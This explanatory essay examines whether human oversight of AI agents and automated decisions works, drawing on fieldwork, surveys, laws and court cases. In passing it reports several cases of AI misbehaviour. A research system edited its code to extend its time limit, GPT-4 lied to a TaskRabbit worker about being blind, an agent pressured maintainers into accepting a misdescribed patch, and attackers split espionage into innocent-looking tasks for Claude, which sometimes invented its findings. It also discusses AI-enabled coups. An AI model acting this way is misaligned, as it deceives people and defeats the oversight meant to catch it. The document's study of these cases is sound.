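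Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among all three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These reviewers were not people either, but their disagreement illustrates a problem for any limit on requests. Someone has to decide which actions the reviewer never sees, and reasonable people may disagree about them.

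### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines people whose job was to find agents' mistakes. Passi and Singh spent time with a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists gave coding agents ordinary research tasks and judged the results. These researchers did not watch the agents continuously, and Passi and Singh did not measure how many errors the researchers caught. The study is useful because it shows how they found particular errors.

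One task used video of fruit flies under a light that turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so the team at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group. Checking only the answer would have missed the error, and the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result with another group of flies.

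Auditing the steps agents take is slow, even for simple work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The answer was two city names. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, someone would need half an hour to read the messages. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh consider such explanations a poor substitute for a record, because they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

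In another task, the agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment. The lead researcher, Ryo, plotted the positions of the two front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so when one line rises, the other should fall. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong before the classification begins, and Ryo can see it at a glance. Passi and Singh call such signals method-critical cues and recommend that developers design monitoring around them, so that a supervisor sees a few telling signs rather than a complete log.

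A quick check like this catches some errors and misses others. Python numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, each label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs and the lines in the plot still alternate, so the plot looks right. A reviewer who relies on the plot could have a catch rate near 100% for mistakes that visibly change it and near zero for this one.

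The researchers also argued about how much to tell an agent in advance, which Passi and Singh call steering. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper code. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. The project's supervisor, Rachel, worried that a detailed prompt could give away the solution, so the test would measure the researchers' method rather than the agent's ability. Outside a test, including the solution would be welcome, but an expert has to write it, which reduces the benefit of delegating.

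Steering also includes fixed limits, such as which folders an agent can open or how long it can run. Passi and Singh give an example of a limit that failed. Sakana AI, a software company, tested a system for automating research whose experiments were supposed to finish within a time limit. When some ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Such limits protect a pipeline only if the agent cannot change them.

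Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight needs knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. They think developers mostly provide the last, through pause buttons and approval prompts, because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Ryo's work in the laboratory suggests how much the other three matter. He could read his plot because he knew how flies walk. He had chosen to classify the movement with a fixed speed threshold, although other methods could also have worked, because he could see the threshold on the graph.

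### Watching and interrupting

According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found from records of millions of sessions that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code allowed automatic approval more often than other users, and also interrupted the agent more often. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when necessary.

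Experienced users may have stopped checking each request because watching the whole process works better for them. Following the output gives them context that a single prompt lacks and lets them pay attention when the agent reaches a delicate part. But the finding has other explanations. An agent that runs without pausing does more between messages, so its user has more to interrupt. People who enjoy supervising an agent closely may also be more likely to use the product long enough to count as experienced.

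The survey offers little evidence that developers make up for approving actions without close review by monitoring their agents more. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often for six of the seven types of action surveyed. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that some developers may have shifted their attention from approvals to monitoring. The answers are self-reported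 and come from a single point in time, so they don't establish causation.

Interruption works best when harm builds up gradually. If an agent misunderstands a task and starts rewriting twenty files, a developer who notices at the fifth file can save the other fifteen. But interrupting an agent after it has posted a password online doesn't undo the leak. The developers in the survey mostly interrupted for gradual problems. Interruption may therefore help keep an agent on course but do little to prevent a sudden disaster.

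AISI's own staff had the same difficulty. They could stop any run at will, and they ended all of them within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. But the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, and nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

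### The measures that researchers propose

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues collected more than twenty measures to help people supervise agents, but they tested none of them. The table matches the measures to the closest tests described so far, many of which involved other kinds of work. A dash marks a measure that Mitchell and colleagues adapted from earlier work and that none of those tests covers.

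| Measure | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Record one's own view first, or choose whether to see the AI system's answer | – |
| Answer a question at important moments, such as what evidence would change one's mind | – |
| Verify explicitly before a consequential step | Tested on agents: catch rates from 13.6% (Anthropic) to 76% (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Limit what the agent may do without approval | Tested on a simulated agent: users' own rules blocked less overreach than approving every action (Yan) |
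| Review related actions as a batch | – |
| Let software check what needs no human judgement | Tested on agents: the classifier blocked 89% of planted commands (Anthropic) |
| Design the screen to direct attention | Tested on simulated requests: refusals of violations rose from 45% to 76% (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Track review times and refusal rates for signs of fatigue | – |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
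| Plant known errors | Used to measure reviewers (Anthropic), not yet to improve them |
| Check whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested |
| Audit past decisions and compare the agent's account with its logs | Fieldwork without catch rates (Passi and Singh) |
| Practise the task regularly without AI | – |
| Train people to evaluate output and notice their own lapses | Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse with flawed advice |
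| Schedule breaks, rotation and shifts | Breaks reduced the decline in Mackworth's watch-keeping test |
| Choose reviewers with relevant expertise | Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better |
| Keep reviewers separate from those who benefit from approval | – |
| Reward careful review and remove targets that discourage it | Accountability had no significant effect on pilots |

The clearest improvement in the table came from changing what reviewers could see. The evidence for changing the reviewers, through training or accountability, is weaker. That may be partly due to study design, since the doctors' trial had no untrained group and so could not show how much the course helped. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together, and point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits still work after a reviewer's judgement has faded. They also accept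 that the measures have drawbacks. Practising without AI, for instance, uses up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

### What the successes have in common

The people who caught something had evidence that the agent had not prepared for them. Demir ran the code. Ryo compared the agent's work with the way flies walk, and his colleagues examined the steps behind a plausible answer. Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line comparisons that software produces between old and new versions of a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or the reading of secret files without close review.

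Refusing also did little harm in these cases, and doing nothing was safe. The malicious change would have stayed out of the project if the project's creator had been away. The laboratory could run the task again, so it lost only time by rejecting a result. Doing nothing is also safe at an approval gate, though it delays the work. It is not safe when someone is monitoring an agent that acts without waiting for approval.

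The reviewers had few decisions to make, and they had set out to look for mistakes. The laboratory's whole project was to judge agents' work. The project's creator had to decide about one change from a stranger. A company that wants similar conditions for its staff has to send them fewer requests without hiding the dangerous ones, and pay for time that produces nothing visible on most days.

Ownership and the right to refuse are not enough on their own. In another incident, an agent submitted a patch to Anaconda, a Linux installer, and described it as a fix for a boot failure, but the patch did something apparently unrelated. When other maintainers objected to the agent's patches, it replied with generated justifications, which reportedly overwhelmed the responsible maintainer into accepting a change. Demir faced the same kind of pressure and began to doubt himself. He was able to settle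 the question by running the code, because the result didn't depend on how well the agent argued.

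## Does a rule that a human must decide produce a real check?

Some organisations keep a person in a pipeline because the law requires it. Lawmakers who distrust automated decisions could ban them or demand proof of their accuracy, but requiring a person to take part is simpler. The protection this gives depends largely on what counts as taking part, which lawmakers have defined in several ways.

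### What three laws require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Langer and colleagues explain that these include systems for critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A coding agent that deletes old branches does not obviously belong to any of these areas, so Article 14 probably does not apply to most of the approval gates that researchers have tested.

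According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias. The deployer must choose competent overseers under another article, and it also decides how many cases each of them handles in an hour, which may matter more. Awareness seems a weak remedy in any case, since the pilots who shut down an engine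 after a false fire warning knew that a warning alone did not prove there was a fire.

Article 14 generally allows a system to act without waiting for a person, so someone with a stop button may be enough. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But European or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

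None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to the systems covered by another.

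Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions if, for example, the person consents or a contract makes them necessary. In those two cases, according to the text reproduced in Devereux Chambers' *Autonomous decision making*, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The word "solely" allows an organisation to add an employee who clicks "confirm" and argue that the decision is no longer fully automated.

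California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that tries to close this gap for dismissals and workplace discipline. It covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a person's judgement. From 1 July 2027, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on such software for these decisions. An employer that relies on it "primarily" must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

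California's default therefore favours the employee, since the software's recommendation has no effect until somebody finds support for it. Its weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the recommendation with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse scanner fails to record a third of one worker's parcels, and the software recommends dismissal for slow work. A manager who checks the scanner's records will see the same low count and corroborate the recommendation. An interview with the shift supervisor might reveal the fault, but the law lets the employer choose the evidence.

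National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law also does not define "primarily". An employer could claim that the software was one factor among several and skip the corroboration. The bill's predecessor, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

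### How courts have treated nominal involvement

Two European courts have decided whether the mere presence of people takes a decision outside Article 22. The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A person known as OQ challenged a data protection authority's refusal to act against the company. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the banks that bought its scores decided on loans themselves.

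The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so it did not matter that bank employees took part. In *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information called the judgment ground-breaking for AI-based decisions in general.

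The ruling makes it harder for each company to point to the other's role. But it relies on something close to an approval rate, which doesn't show how carefully staff reviewed each case. Two banks could each follow 98 of every 100 low scores, one after reading every file and the other without opening any. The CJEU was deciding who owes legal duties to the applicant, and for that purpose the score's influence matters more than how attentive the staff are.

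Uber closed drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud, without contacting them personally beforehand, and the drivers lost their income from the app, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found in April 2023 that these reviews were only symbolic. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

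A test of the reviewer's authority and competence resembles the counterfactual test for a safeguard, but uses those qualities as a proxy for the outcome. A court can establish both from job descriptions, training records and testimony, but it usually cannot establish whether a particular reviewer would have noticed a particular mistake. A qualified employee with full authority may click through a hundred cases an hour and still pass this test.

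The drivers' case was about access to information, and the court found that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four. An explanation of why an algorithm flagged an account may help a driver contest the closure, but it doesn't restore the account.

### Claims in 1.2 seconds

Insurance law in many American states requires a company's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that software at the insurer Cigna compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each illness, and flagged mismatches. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2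 seconds on each.

At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full working time of more than 70 doctors over the same two months. The former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors and would not be efficient.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. It also stressed that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them. The figures measure only time. Many of the denials may have been correct under patients' policies, and nobody published a count of those that were not.

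In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way, with a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. At that cost, Cigna would have lost money by refusing these claims. The duty of review had protected patients partly by making small denials expensive, and signing denials in batches removed that protection, even though a doctor's name still appeared on the letter.

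Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would re-examine the other 285,000. A Maryland physician who appealed the denial of a $350 blood test lost the first round and won only when an independent reviewer judged the test necessary, seven months after he had it. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members later sued in California, alleging that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

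### Targets in twenty seconds

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) gives a far graver account of nominal review, from the war in Gaza. It describes an Israeli system that rated nearly everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army approved the system for general use about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred cases and finding the system about 90% accurate.

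One senior officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and handled dozens a day. He checked only whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He told the magazine he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His check could catch the system's mistakes only when it had marked a woman. If an officer approved 50 men a day and the system was wrong about one in ten of them, he would approve the killing of about five wrongly identified men a day.

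The Israeli military disputes this. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully assess them without access to the military's systems.

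The IDF's reply describes its directives, while the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate on these points, since a directive can require an independent examination that hardly anyone carries out. But the two accounts directly contradict each other on what kind of system it was and whether the army had told officers to rely on it.

In both the army and Cigna accounts, the organisation had settled in advance how little time a review would take. According to the officers, the army knew that about one target in ten was wrong, which is a very high base rate, and its commanders kept pressing for more targets. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards that counted the claims they had cleared. Fading attention and the rarity of danger therefore do not explain these cases well, and a rule that only tells the reviewer to pay attention would have changed little.

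### Rules that reassure

Even with enough time, a reviewer may not correct the fault that the rule is supposed to catch. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on hiring and lending decisions made by human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Professionals who decided without AI showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Their answers also showed a need for guidance on when to override the system.

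Discrimination is especially hard to recognise when reviewing one case at a time. Suppose a system rejects 40% of women and 30% of equally qualified men. Each rejected woman looks much like any other rejected applicant, and three quarters of them would have been rejected as men too. Detecting the difference reliably would take a sample of about 360 women and 360 men. A manager who sees a dozen applications has almost no chance of noticing it, however conscientious, while an auditor with a year's records could find it in an afternoon. For this kind of harm, a law would do better to require people to audit the records than to require a person at each decision.

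In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies as a result make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because agencies can answer critics by promising a human check without fixing the algorithm. Agencies and the companies that sell to them can then avoid responsibility for the harm.

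The second flaw Green identifies depends on what agencies would do without the rule. If a police department would buy an unreliable system anyway, the human reviewer makes the purchase look better but does not cause it. If critics would otherwise have stopped the purchase, the rule does harm even if the reviewer catches a few errors. For example, if a system wrongly flags 1,000 people a year and the reviewer clears 200 of them, it still harms 800 people whom nobody would have flagged without it. Green surveys the wording of policies and evidence on how people perform, neither of which can show how often an agency would have given up a system without the offer of a human check.

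He proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work, instead of leaving reviewers' performance to be judged afterward. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. He does not conclude that governments should drop human reviewers.

### Where the blame lands

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can also take the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation at short notice. Public accounts focused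 more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had put them in that position.

A programmer who approves a harmful command is in a similar position. The log records the approval and the time, but not that the prompt was uninformative or the eightieth that day. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature, although the company had written the list and designed the process. An organisation might even prefer a weak reviewer to none, since the reviewer costs little and gives it somebody to hold responsible.

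Making reviewers bear more of the harm gives them more reason to read carefully. But if this shifts blame away from the company, the company has less reason to provide the time and information that make reading useful. Suppose a failure costs $1 million and the company can pass half of that on to the reviewer. A better review screen that prevents one such failure every ten years saves $100,000 a year in total, but only $50,000 of that goes to the company. If the screen costs $70,000 a year, the company won't buy it.

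The law can also place blame on those higher up in an organization. The Amsterdam court treated the symbolic reviews as Uber's failing, without asking which employee had clicked. The experts interviewed in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* similarly argued that people made the choices behind Lavender, through a chain of command that decided how to use the system.

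### The case for requiring a person anyway

The strongest argument for these rules is that they give outsiders something to enforce. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews caused a scandal because state law required a medical review. When ProPublica described the process to Maryland's insurance regulator, the regulator said that doctors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with the law. Without that requirement, a company could deny claims by software alone, and regulators would have no grounds to object to the speed.

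A named person can also answer questions. A court can ask a reviewer what was on the screen, how long a typical case took, whether they ever refused and what happened when they did. Former Cigna doctors and Israeli officers gave journalists much of what the public knows about these two systems. Software keeps logs, but the organisation usually controls them, whereas a reviewer can resign or talk to a reporter. Reviewers can provide this evidence even if they never caught an error, although it comes too late for the people already harmed.

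Courts and legislators can refine a duty once they see how organisations get around it. The GDPR's word "solely" left room for a nominal reviewer. The CJEU narrowed that room by looking at how much weight the score carried, and the Amsterdam court by looking at whether the review was more than symbolic. California's law goes further by specifying what the reviewer must do. Also, once someone shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used such software in a disciplinary decision, the law requires the employer to prove that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. The evidence that would settle this is usually available only to the employer.

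Enforcement can still be too weak to change behaviour. California's civil penalty is $500 per violation. If corroborating a decision takes three hours of a manager's time, worth $150, the fine alone justifies the expense only when the employer would otherwise expect to be fined in more than 30% of cases. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, which would raise the expected cost considerably for a large employer with many violations.

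All of these remedies also need someone who knows about the harm and can complain. A dismissed driver or a patient with a bill knows about it, but a person whose records an agent has leaked may never learn who approved the action, and someone killed by a mistaken airstrike cannot appeal. The rules work best for individual harms that the affected person is told about in writing.

### What a rule would have to measure

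Langer and colleagues compare two methods, the simpler of which is a checklist. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, that staff have been trained, and that somebody has the authority to refuse. An office that approves everything could still meet every item, so a rule would also need a test with planted errors.

Such a test can be fairly small if it covers a whole department. Suppose a law required reviewers to catch more than 80% of serious errors, and an inspector planted 100 of them among ordinary cases. If a department could miss at most 13 and still pass, one with a true catch rate of 80% would pass only about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% would pass about 88% of the time. Testing reviewers individually would be unfair, because a reviewer given 14 planted errors would have to catch all of them to provide the same assurance, and one with a true catch rate of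 90% would fail more than three times in four. Testing the department also puts the responsibility on the organisation that sets the workload.

The inspector would need to plant errors at a realistic rate, since people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. The planted errors would have to include the kinds that the software misses. The inspector would also need to measure false alarms, so that a department could not pass by refusing everything.

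Time per case is easier to collect, but it is useful only for detecting reviews that were too quick. An average of 1.2 seconds is enough to show that nobody read the files, but an average of five minutes shows little, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A legal minimum would therefore catch the worst offenders, but everyone else would learn to wait before deciding. Override rates have the same defect, since reviewers can meet any target by overruling the system at random.

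A rule would also have to count decisions that never reach a reviewer, such as denials that an insurer issues automatically. Inspectors would need to repeat the test whenever the software, the screen or the workload changes, because a catch rate measured with last year's model is weak evidence about reviewers who now handle twice as many cases from a more persuasive model.

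## Are people a limit on a plan that needs their work rather than their approval?

Laws on human oversight mostly concern people who judge what an AI system proposes. Many pipelines also need people to do something, such as deliver a parcel, enter a password or run a machine. A company can delete a reviewer's approval step and carry on as before, but a plan that needs a parcel delivered fails if nobody delivers it. Such a plan clearly meets the first of the four conditions, dependence. To limit the plan, though, the person doing the work must also recognise the danger and refuse to help, and whoever runs the plan must be unable to find somebody else.

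### Work that hides its purpose

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed more than 100,000 people, and most of them did not know what they were making. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep the meter needles in the right range. Their machines were separating the kind of uranium that a bomb needs, but most of the women learned this only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

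The project depended on these women, but they could not refuse to build a weapon they had never heard of. They might not have refused even if they had been told, since the country was at war and many would probably have approved. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the physicist Richard Feynman got permission to tell a group of young technicians what their calculations were for. He recalled that they had solved three problems in the previous nine months and then solved nine in the next three months.

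Hiding a plan's aim from the workers makes them less effective, because people who understand a job often find better ways to do it. An AI system that plans the work might reduce this loss, since it can write complete instructions for every small task and answer workers' questions at any hour without mentioning the purpose.

Joseph Rotblat, another physicist at Los Alamos, did know the project's aim. He left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb, and the project went on without him. He had recognised the danger and refused to continue, but others could do the same work.

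### People who work for AI agents

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could gain resources on its own. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, GPT-4 wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had to carry out the model's steps in the browser, so the test was weak evidence about what GPT-4 could do unaided. Many agents can now use a browser themselves.

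The worker asked the right question but had only the requester's word for the answer. The job was also unusual, because solving the CAPTCHA helped software pass a check meant to confirm that a person was present.

AI agents can now hire people more directly. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents pay people for physical tasks such as collecting a parcel or taking photographs. In 2026, the company Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent is the manager and human employees do the physical work.

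The shop's employees can notice a harmful plan more easily than someone who runs a single errand. They see the stock, the customers and each other every day, so they could tell if the agent began ordering something illegal, while the person running the errand sees one parcel and one address. An agent planning a burglary could pay one person to photograph a building's entrances, another to ask when the guards change shift and a third to rent a van.

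An errand worker's refusal also limits the agent less than a reviewer's, because the agent can ask somebody else. Suppose 60% of workers would refuse a suspicious errand, each deciding independently. If the agent asks five of them, the chance that all five refuse is about 8% (0.6^5), so it will probably find a helper. The company that runs the marketplace could make this less likely by letting workers report requests and suspending a sender after the first few reports. Its staff could also look at all of one sender's errands together, which no single worker can do.

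### When the people share the aim

Some operators understand the whole plan and want it to succeed. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

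The attackers built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Much like the women at Oak Ridge, the instances of Claude did the work without knowing what it was for.

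Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign. They chose the target, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to break in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the operator needed 5 to 20 minutes.

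The operators shared the harmful aim, so harm to the target gave them no reason to refuse an action. The design was otherwise good for human oversight, because they had few decisions to make, each came at a point where the stakes rose, and they knew the purpose of the whole plan.

The attackers' review probably made the attacks more effective. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. Reviewers correct a plan to serve their own goals, so a spy's corrections make a theft more likely to succeed.

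The need for human decisions only slightly limited how much the group could do. If a campaign needs five ten-minute decisions, one operator can handle nine campaigns in an eight-hour day.

Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the speed, number and pattern of requests. It could observe only the use of its own product, so it may have missed work the group did by hand elsewhere. The exact share matters little to the question of restraint, since the same people would have approved the thefts even if they had done nine tenths of the work themselves.

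The operation ended because it depended on a company outside the group. Its sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the following ten days. A group that ran an AI model on its own computers would not depend on such a company, though its victims might still notice the intrusion.

### The "many hands" argument

Everyone in a small group of spies can want the plan to succeed, but taking over a country needs far more people, and some of them may object. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company wants its general-purpose models to have, points out that people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refuse, the attempt becomes difficult or impossible. Advanced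 AI could remove this check by doing these people's work instead.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the same concern in more detail. Even dictators rely on others to stay in power, but a leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. The report is about AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, including robots that could fully replace soldiers. It warns that a coup would not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

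The number of people whose work a plan needs might affect the chance that someone's refusal stops it. Suppose a plan needs 50 people, none of whom can be replaced, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses and stops the plan is about 92%. If AI systems take over the work of 45 of them, the chance falls to about 23%, even though each of the remaining five is as likely to refuse as before.

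When people refuse to do the work a plan needs, someone else can usually do it. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. Forethought cites the episode as an example of how reluctance to follow orders can restrain a leader. The refusals alerted people outside the chain of command, whose outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following year. An AI system that simply obeyed would have given those outsiders no such warning.

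Anthropic tries to keep the check by giving it to the AI. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, compares this to conscientious objection and notes that society normally reserves that idea for people whose consciences it believes deserve respect, such as soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. However Claude's conscience is best understood, its value as a check on power depends on whether it refuses reliably.

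There are reasons to doubt that reliability. The constitution applies to general-use Claude models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model that doesn't know the purpose of its task can't refuse on moral grounds, as the spying campaign showed a few months before the constitution appeared. The constitution does advise Claude to think of each reply as a policy for everyone who might send the same request, which may help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

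Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies may provide little more protection than one. A general who persuades one soldier that an illegal order is lawful may still face an objection from the next soldier, but wording that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade most of the others.

Forethought recommends measures that would keep leaders partly dependent on separate people and companies. Governments could buy military AI systems from several suppliers, put small groups of autonomous weapons under different officers, or require several people to approve any order to a large group. Each system could also have a remote off-switch that people control and that works without the AI's cooperation. A leader would then still have to persuade some people, though fewer than in an army of soldiers.

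### What institutions owe to their need for people

The same dependence may matter in ordinary times, when nobody is attempting a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence governments, markets and cultures deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because institutions need their work, taxes and compliance. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. One that needs soldiers cannot do too much harm to the communities they come from. Nobody has to refuse an order for this to work, because a government that expects trouble will adjust its policies in advance.

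If AI systems took over most of the work, institutions would have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to citizens whose taxes they do not need. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI abilities or an AI system that plans to take power. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to recommend, write and explain laws. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, who spend it on what they want, and companies produce accordingly. If AI reduced that share, human wishes would shape less of what the economy produced.

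Losses in one area could also make it harder to defend another. Voters might want a law that protects human jobs, for example, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend part of their profits to defeat it.

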